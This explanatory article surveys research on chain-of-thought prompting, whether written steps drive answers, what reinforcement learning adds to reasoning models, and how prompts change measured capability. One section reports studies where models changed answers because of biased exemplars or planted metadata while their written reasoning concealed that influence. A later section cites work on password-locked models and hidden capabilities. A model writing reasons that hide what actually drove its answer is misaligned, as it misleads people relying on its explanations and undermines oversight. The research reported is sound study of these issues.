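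The argument continued with reasoning models. In 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers, reported that the models' accuracy collapsed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that a training quirk in now-obsolete models had caused the collapse, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem. But he also said it would be interesting to revisit the results, and his remarks included no new scores. A laboratory led by Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, had meanwhile published findings similar to Apple's.

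### New and reworded school problems

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on its test problems or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 newly commissioned problems in the same style. People wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the researchers initially kept the set private.

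The new problems were designed to be as hard as the old ones. When people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models with a larger drop were also somewhat more likely to reproduce the GSM8K test text, which suggests partial memorisation. But even the affected models did not rely on memorisation alone. Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

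These results show that the models did more than repeat stored answers. But the new problems weren't very different from those in GSM8K, because Zhang and colleagues made them as similar as they could.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They gave 25 models the resulting 50 tests of 100 problems, with worked examples in the prompt. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones, as we would expect from contamination, though GPT-4o's average drop was negligible.

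They also found large differences between the 50 tests. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since they wouldn't expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But chance alone produces a lot of variation in tests of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score is

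√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The chance variation is smaller if some problems are much easier than others, but the reported gaps are not clear evidence of fragility. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised a statistical objection of this kind in 2025.

The more serious result comes from problems that include an irrelevant detail. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and the open model Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model did worse on problems like this, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, generally didn't help,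 although a few weaker models improved considerably.

Even when given eight solutions to the same question, the model still subtracts the five small kiwis, although their size doesn't affect the count. A defender could say that school problems rarely include useless numbers, so a reader may reasonably look for a use for the five. That might explain an occasional mistake, but it is a poor explanation for this one.

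The weakness doesn't seem to have lasted in the leading models. By March 2026, they scored near the maximum on altered school problems, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. That success doesn't show that the 2022 models could have done the same, because developers have since trained their models heavily on mathematics.

### Whether the steps produce the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. It can be useful without being faithful, because the steps may be necessary for a correct calculation but leave out something else that influenced the result. A model may also write plausible reasons for an answer it would have given anyway.

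Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains can leave out important influences on a model's answer. In one experiment, they arranged multiple-choice exemplars so that the right answer was always A. One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. With ordinary exemplars, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and called the sentence plausible. When every exemplar's answer was A, which for this question meant "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Across 13 tasks, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points, and the chains almost never mentioned them.

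In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the answer depended on the steps. They cut chains short or inserted mistakes, then had the model continue. In the cafeteria problem, one could change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 5". If the model then answered 11, it would be using the written result, but if it still answered 9, it would have found the number some other way. Cutting the chain short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The steps therefore mattered most on the kind of problem where Sprague and colleagues later found the largest gains.

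Reasoning models don't necessarily disclose more of what influenced their answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from D to C after they added metadata that gave C as the answer. Its chain of thought argued for C and didn't mention the metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, 39%. A model could use a hint on these questions without writing it down, which would be harder in a long calculation.

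According to Quanta Magazine, a 2025 study by Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that when leading open reasoning models answered mathematics questions, 30% to 60% of the steps they wrote had little effect on their answers. Removing half of the steps barely lowered the models' scores.

This can be true even though He and colleagues found that erasing the whole chain removed most of their models' accuracy. Long chains often repeat a result or check it several times, so a model can lose many sentences, though not all of them, and still have every number it needs. The text can therefore affect the answer even when much of it is redundant. The same applies to the vehicle task, where a different instruction about what to look for changed how well GPT-4o did with written steps.

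In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained a small model on solutions to a formal problem, replacing the correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones. It solved the problems at least as well as a model trained only on correct steps, which sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. A network can therefore learn to benefit from text that doesn't describe a valid method, much as Pfau and colleagues' networks learned to use rows of dots, but these results don't show that ordinary models do so on arithmetic.

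### Imitation or reasoning

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati's group urged researchers to stop calling the words a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking" traces. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written words make a useful continuation more likely whether or not they describe a sound method, much as muttering to yourself can bring back a memory. He accepts that the models solve hard problems, but thinks they have seen enough examples of correct steps to piece together plausible solutions, especially in mathematics and programming, where developers can check the results during training.

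Bubeck takes the opposite view and says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. When asked whether outside software had helped, Bubeck said OpenAI had released the chain of thought for anyone to read. The released text was actually a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

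If models mostly imitate familiar solutions, their success should fall as problems become less like their training text. Their failures with tall stacks of blocks and the extra kiwis fit this well. Equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k are only mildly surprising, because the new problems closely resemble the old ones. GPT-4 Turbo's ability to follow thirty coin flips after seeing only short examples is more surprising, although the task takes little more than counting. The solution to the unit distance problem is harder to explain, since no correct solution existed for the model to copy. Kambhampati can answer that the model may have combined familiar steps in a new way, but mathematicians often do that too. The more his account allows for this, the less it differs from the view he opposes.

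If reasoning means solving new multi-step problems reliably, the results on longer stacks are hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning improved. Someone who can stack three blocks by following a rule can usually stack ten, but GPT-4 often couldn't. Unfaithful chains are less of a problem. Liu and colleagues point out that people who learn an artificial grammar can often recognise correct strings without being able to say how. Nobody concludes from this that they haven't learned the grammar.

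The results from 2022 support a narrower description than either side's. When they wrote out steps, the largest models became much better at calculating and at tracking a changing situation. They could apply these skills to new problems that resembled familiar ones, but no one had shown that they could reliably follow a procedure however long it was. Linzen thinks this reliability matters whether or not people call it reasoning. Outsiders can test the newest commercial models for it only by their final answers, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

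## What later training for reasoning added

In 2022, users had to ask a model to write out its steps, but by 2025 developers were training models to do it by default. These reasoning models solve far more problems than the base models they start from. Because training changes the weights, it could have taught the models something new or made them regularly produce solutions that the base models wrote only occasionally.

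### Training a model on its own solutions

In March 2022, two months after Wei and colleagues' paper, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used step-by-step prompting to produce training data. The researchers started with GPT-J, a small open model that gained nothing from the trigger phrase in Kojima and colleagues' tests, and thousands of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. They prompted GPT-J with ten exemplars to write a chain of thought for each question, then fine-tuned the original model on the chains that ended in the right answer. The improved model attempted the questions again, and they repeated the process until its score stopped rising.

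Questions that the model never got right added nothing to this training set, so the researchers put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write steps leading to it. They removed the hint before training, making these solutions look as if the model had found them alone.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5% after training for reasoning, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone and 36.6% with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The gain was even larger on addition problems. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds of training it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right. Training achieved much more than prompting did on these tasks, although some of the training solutions relied on hints.

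OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made training on a model's own solutions a standard part of development. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and its weights are adjusted based on the scores. OpenAI kept the details of its method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method and released its model's weights, and other groups soon repeated the procedure on smaller open models. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Most later studies of what reinforcement learning adds do the same, so that this training is the only difference between the base model and the trained one.

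### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The procedure works for any problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a programming task with automatic tests.

1. The current model writes several solutions to the same problem, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It usually ignores the steps.
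3. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better-than-average solutions become more probable and those of worse-than-average solutions less probable. Most versions limit how far the probabilities can move in one update.
5. The updated model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of rounds.

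Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. In its standard form, the comparison in step 3 gives each solution an advantage A:

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces every token in a right solution equally, including any that were irrelevant or mistaken.

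If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight attempts, compared with 57% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works mainly on problems the model can already sometimes solve, which is a good reason to expect it to strengthen existing abilities. New abilities are still possible, because practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one from 1% to 10%, and the model then starts to learn from the harder problem too.

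### Estimating pass@k

To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers give it many attempts and measure pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers don't know the true chance of success on each attempt, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples.

The usual estimator comes from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI about models that write programs. The researchers sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

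pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one.

For example, suppose a model gives 10 answers to a problem and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 answers, and 56 of them use only the 8 wrong ones. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Researchers average these estimates over all the problems in a test. A simpler method would take the observed success rate of 20% and calculate 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, but its estimates are too low on average.

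### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics tests used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, which contained no examples.

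With one attempt per problem, the trained models were clearly better, one of them by nearly 30%. But their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models find solutions more efficiently but did not give them new ways to reason. They also calculated how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' solutions, and found that the base models could have produced them.

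One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. Answers on AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing blindly would be right on 12% of the problems within 128 attempts and on 64% within 1,024. Models whose answers vary more, as those of base models usually do, have more chances of hitting the right number.

To check for this, the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model solved 25 of these and had at least one sound chain for 24. The trained model also solved 25 and had a sound chain for 23. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model had a sound chain for five of the six that they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The pattern was similar in programming, where an incorrect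 program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But the programming comparisons started from models that developers had already fine-tuned, so they can't show what pretraining alone provided.

These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but six AIME problems are too few to show how much guessing contributes on that test. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller reversal in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 512 samples per problem.

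| Attempts allowed | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

At 256 attempts, the difference is less than one problem for the smaller model and less than two for the larger. With that many attempts, blind guessing would solve about 23% of the problems, so the bottom row shows the models' reasoning less clearly than the top row. The table supports the finding that the trained models' advantage disappears, but it is weak evidence that training removed abilities.

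Two models can also get the same score by solving different problems, so a tie in the bottom row doesn't prove that the base model could solve everything its trained version could.

### Better sampling without training

If training mainly makes a model's good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power, which makes likely answers much more common relative to unlikely ones.

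Low-temperature sampling, which raises each token's probability to a power separately, gives a different result. Suppose a model can start an answer with A or B. Starting with A leads to only one complete answer, which has a probability of 40%. Starting with B leads to one of two complete answers, each with a probability of 30%. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and chooses B 84% of the time. The method in *Reasoning with Sampling* compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and chooses A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete answer.

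A program can't list every possible answer, so the researchers used an approximation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version mainly by comparing the probabilities of the two versions. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. The method requires no training or answer key, but on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model generated nearly nine times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling.

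The table compares this method, called power sampling, with GRPO training. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
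| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Low-temperature sampling achieved two-thirds of the gain from training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and power sampling achieved most of the rest. A large part of the benefit of training on this test was therefore available without changing the model's weights. The results for Phi-3.5-mini are less useful because training barely helped it in mathematics and made it worse at programming. Power sampling's lead of almost 60 points over the trained model on HumanEval therefore mostly reflects an unsuccessful training run. Phi-3.5-mini was also an instruction-tuned model, not a base model.

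Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried it on AIME with the two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely token, and both trained models did better. More answers ended in repetition or without a final result. Favouring probable answers helps when the base model's probable answers are usually right, and on AIME they are right less often.

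### Fixing the first two tokens

An even simpler intervention sometimes works as well as training. In 2022, starting text-davinci-002's answer with "First," was almost as effective as the full trigger phrase. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for similar openings for recent base models. For each model, they took the 20 two-token openings it was most likely to write and had it answer 30 training problems 16 times with each opening. They chose the opening that made the model's answers agree most often, so they didn't need to know which answers were right.

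For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, again about the same as after training. The answers became longer, but length alone didn't explain the gain, because some other openings made Olmo's answers about twice as long again and lowered its score.

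In these experiments, much of the effect of reinforcement learning was to make these useful openings more common. During training, the probability of starting with each model's chosen opening rose from 14% to 65% for Olmo-3-7B and from 4% to 58% for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers gave the base and trained models the same text to continue, their predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that.

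The openings had this effect because of the training data. Olmo-3 had gone through mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses a more selective mix of text, including reasoning written by other models. Of those synthetic solutions, 83% began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the mix and repeated the mid-training. With the unedited data, starting with "Chicken" had led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, and 2.4% of its answers on MATH-500 were correct. With the edited data, the same opening led to 37.2% correct answers.

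They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". After this, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% correct answers and "Think step by step" gave 15%. A phrase can therefore lead a model to reason because it appeared near reasoning in training, even if its meaning is unrelated to solving problems.

Differences in training data complicate comparisons with the models of 2022. A base model like Olmo-3 was trained on many long chains of thought, whereas GPT-3 finished training before language models produced much of this kind of text. The finding that a few words can bring out reasoning in Olmo-3 shows that reinforcement learning added little in that case, but it doesn't show that ordinary web text was enough to produce that ability. Wang, Dravid and colleagues also found no opening words that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

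### Where "Wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking a step. DeepSeek reported that such words became much more frequent during R1-Zero's training, and described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-examine its work. Many readers took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had produced a new way of thinking.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints. They found 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points in these models, but 17 of them still almost never wrote "wait". One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because of the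 prompt format.

The word usually came from training data. In Olmo-3, it appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main part of pretraining and 4 times per thousand after mid-training. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to more than 12. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on other models' reasoning, starting from a base that didn't use the word, and 13 of them began using it.

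Accuracy can clearly improve a lot without the word "wait", and finding the word in a trained model is poor evidence that reinforcement learning created the habit of checking. But a model can check its work without writing "wait", so the study gives more direct evidence about the origin of a visible sign of reasoning than about the origin of the ability itself. There was one exception among the 18, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that began to write "Wait" before corrections during reinforcement learning. Its base model had used the word once in more than 430,000 tokens.

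### The choices that training changes

On AIME, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that starting the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's answers with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the opening alone gave about a third of the improvement from training.

A further test ran the base and trained models together on the same growing text to locate the rest of the gain. The base model sampled each token as usual unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case the program inserted the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and brought accuracy to 18.4%, recovering roughly 90% of the gain. After the same "Alright" opening, the later substitutions added 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions was much less effective, so the benefit came mainly from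 the trained model's choices.

In 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had missed in all 16 attempts, three-quarters of the tokens substituted by the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings or words such as "Wait". But some substitutions mattered a great deal. In one solution, the trained model added "Wait" after reaching a total of 809, which led to a check for double-counting. Simple rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of position lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%, because they often interrupted sound reasoning. Among other things, training made the model better at recognizing when a check would help.

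The combined system also solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, more than either the trained model or the base model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. It kept more of the base model's variety while using the trained model's better choices. This counts against the view that a tie between base and trained models at 256 attempts means training added nothing useful. But the base model still wrote 96% of each solution, so the experiment doesn't show that training created abilities from nothing.

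The results on first tokens don't directly contradict this. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found that two tokens matched the effect of training, but it used a larger Qwen model and a different training set than the AIME experiment, and it allowed almost 32,000 tokens per answer rather than about 8,000. An opening can also match the effect of a short or modest training run more easily than that of a run that has improved the model's choices later in an answer.

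### Evidence that training adds ability

A direct test is to give a base model more attempts at the problems it solves only after further training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

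This is strong evidence that the base model could already solve these particular problems. They weren't far from its usual performance, though, since a single random sample was right 23.5% of the time on average and four attempts were enough for 60% of the problems. The result provides little evidence about problems that a base model solves once in ten thousand attempts, or never.

In another experiment, on an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size, the researchers measured correctness and format separately. A short period of training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Much of this gain came from putting the answer where the grading program expected it, since the share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Adjusting the network's internal numbers directly, without training, had about the same effect.

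Longer training had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps. The improvement therefore wasn't only in presentation, and Du and colleagues regard it as a modest but real gain in reasoning. But a model can raise its average by solving familiar problems more reliably, so the higher score doesn't by itself prove that the model had moved beyond what its base model could do.

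Mingjie Liu and colleagues make that stronger claim in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argue that long training on varied tasks expands the range of problems a model can solve, and they report cases in which the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model, from training that presents problems in a planned order. Both claims fit how the algorithm learns. Success on one group of problems can enable the model to solve harder ones, and a short training run may end before this has happened often enough to matter.

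The earlier results with large numbers of attempts therefore apply to particular training runs and don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues themselves call for longer training and better ways of exploring new solutions. They also found that distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions from a stronger one, can add ways of reasoning that the base model lacked. Developers often combine distillation with reinforcement learning, so a finished reasoning model may have gained abilities from distillation, which most of these experiments leave out.

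Greater reliability is valuable even if training adds no new abilities. Someone who gives a model a problem usually wants one answer, and can't pick the right one out of 256 unless they already know how to check it. A model that goes from one success in a hundred attempts to ninety is much more useful to that person, even though the ability was already latent by the definition used for the 2022 models.

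### Small models, mathematics and Qwen

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders generally can't repeat the comparisons on the leading commercial models, because developers don't release the base versions. Those models also get far more training than the research models did, in several stages.

Most of the tests use mathematics because its answers are easy to check. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) went beyond mathematics, using tasks from cognitive psychology. They tested Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a thinking mode that produces a long chain of thought. With thinking mode off, they used a set of specialised prompts to have the model break up each question, consider it from several angles and check its answer. Large enough models prompted this way matched or outperformed the thinking mode in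 arithmetic, programming, judging probabilities and learning from rewards. They did worse on two tasks involving uncertain choices, including one in which the player decides how far to inflate a balloon that might burst.

Some abilities may thus be harder to bring out with prompts than mathematical ability. But both modes use the same trained weights, so the prompted model may have relied on skills it gained in later training. The study compares two ways of using a reasoning model and can't show what its base model could do.

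Many of the experiments also use Qwen models, which may have seen the test problems. In 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and found that it could often complete the rest word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B rarely could. If a base model has memorised a solution, repeated sampling or a well-chosen opening may retrieve it, which will look like latent reasoning. Contamination of this kind therefore favours the conclusion that the ability was already present. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised some Qwen models' scores on mathematics tests, which suggests that training can raise these scores without teaching any mathematics.

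Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed problems from the 2022 and 2023 AIME exams from their reinforcement learning data. This prevents the trained model from having an unfair advantage over its base, but the base model could still have seen the problems in pretraining. They also repeated their main test on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-3B, where borrowing the trained model's choices recovered 86.5% of the gain, compared with 88.6% to 106.6% for the Qwen models. The finding that a small share of tokens carries most of the improvement is therefore not limited to Qwen. The claim that a short opening can replace training has less support outside Qwen, since the method worked on Olmo but failed on Llama.

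### What became of the 2022 prompts

As models began to write steps by default, asking for them made less difference. Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School measured this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). For models without special training for reasoning, asking them to think step by step still raised average scores a little, but it made answers more variable and sometimes led to errors on questions they otherwise answered correctly. For reasoning models, it helped little or not at all and made responses slower.

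They also found that many recent models without this training wrote out steps without being asked. Kojima and colleagues' large gain on MultiArith depended on a model that normally answered at once. A model that already writes out its steps does so with or without the phrase, so adding it makes little difference.

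## What the finding changed in testing and forecasting

The prompts from 2022 matter less now, but the results remain a warning that a model's published test score could be far below what the same model achieved with another prompt. This matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities and to people who forecast progress by extending past scores.

### Scores as lower bounds

A test score belongs to a model in a particular setup, which includes the prompt, the way a program picks tokens, the number of attempts and any tools. A model's best score is the highest over all possible setups, but testers try only a few:

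best possible score = max over all setups ≥ max over the setups tried

A low score shows that the tested setups failed, but another might work. Gwern Branwen made this point to GPT-3's users in July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen wrote that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a better prompt and better settings nearly always turned up eventually. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quoted the remark about sampling on 18 July, one day after the two dated posts about solving problems step by step. *NN Inner Monologue* later applied the remark to step-by-step prompting.

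In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) similarly warned policymakers and other newcomers that brief interactions with these models are often misleading.

Taken to an extreme, the principle would make any claim about a model impossible to refute, because someone could always blame the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, limit it to reasonable prompts, meaning prompts that don't themselves supply the ability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Even with this limit, they say, showing that a model lacks an ability is difficult because a prompt that works may be hard to find.

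Reporting the highest of many scores can also overstate what a model can do. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and testers try each on 100 questions. Chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, and if these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 59%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its score on another.

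### Six scores for one model

In 2022, the largest PaLM model's results on GSM8K depended a lot on the test setup. Kojima and colleagues list six results for the model, some their own and some from other papers. Google didn't retrain it between these tests.

| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.5% |
| Eight ordinary exemplars | 17.9% |
| Trigger phrase | 43.0% |
| Eight worked exemplars | 56.9% |
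| Trigger phrase, majority vote | 70.1% |
| Worked exemplars, majority vote | 74.4% |

In early 2022, researchers usually tested large models with ordinary examples in the prompt, and PaLM scored 17.9% this way. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in the usual setup and its score in the best known setup. For PaLM on this test, the gap was 56.5 percentage points.

The last two rows use a method called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it two months after the first paper on chain-of-thought prompting. In ordinary step-by-step prompting, a program always takes the most likely next token, so the model writes one solution. In self-consistency, the program chooses tokens partly at random and the model writes many solutions, 40 in these experiments. The program then returns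 the most common final answer, ignoring the steps.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer, and its wrong answers vary, with none appearing more than 10% of the time. A single solution is wrong more often than right. But among 40 solutions, about 16 will agree on the right answer and no more than about 4 on the most common wrong one, so the right answer nearly always wins a vote. Voting relies on the mistakes being varied. If a model subtracts the five small kiwis in most of its solutions to the fruit-picking problem, the vote will return 185.

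Unlike pass@k, majority voting needs no answer key, so a user who doesn't know the answer can get the full benefit, although the model has to write 40 solutions instead of one. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1%, practically the same as a simple count, because the adjusted probabilities were about equal.

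Voting also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of step-by-step prompt on GSM8K. With a single solution, PaLM scored 13.9 points higher with worked exemplars than with the trigger phrase, but with voting the difference was only 4.3 points. Much of the exemplars' benefit was therefore greater reliability, since with the phrase alone PaLM already reached the right answer more often than any particular wrong one on about 70% of the problems.

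Writers on AI risk use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that people could get from an existing model but don't yet know how to use. An elicitation gap is the difference in performance between two tested setups, while an overhang also includes what a model could do in setups nobody has found. GPT-3 had an overhang on MultiArith in 2020, and only scattered users knew of it for a year and a half. PaLM had a much smaller overhang of this kind because Google tested it with worked examples before presenting it.

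### What a better prompt is worth in training

A gain of 39 points on GSM8K is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the amount of computation used in training. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

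1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Google trained all the PaLM models on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their number of parameters. On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better with written steps than PaLM with 540 billion did without them. Step-by-step prompting therefore helped at least as much as multiplying training compute by 540/62, or about nine.

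This figure is a minimum because the smaller model scored much higher than the larger one. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) lists the smaller model's score with steps as 33.0%, compared with 17.9% for the larger model answering directly. Nobody had trained a PaLM large enough to reach 33% by answering directly, so the true figure is unknown.

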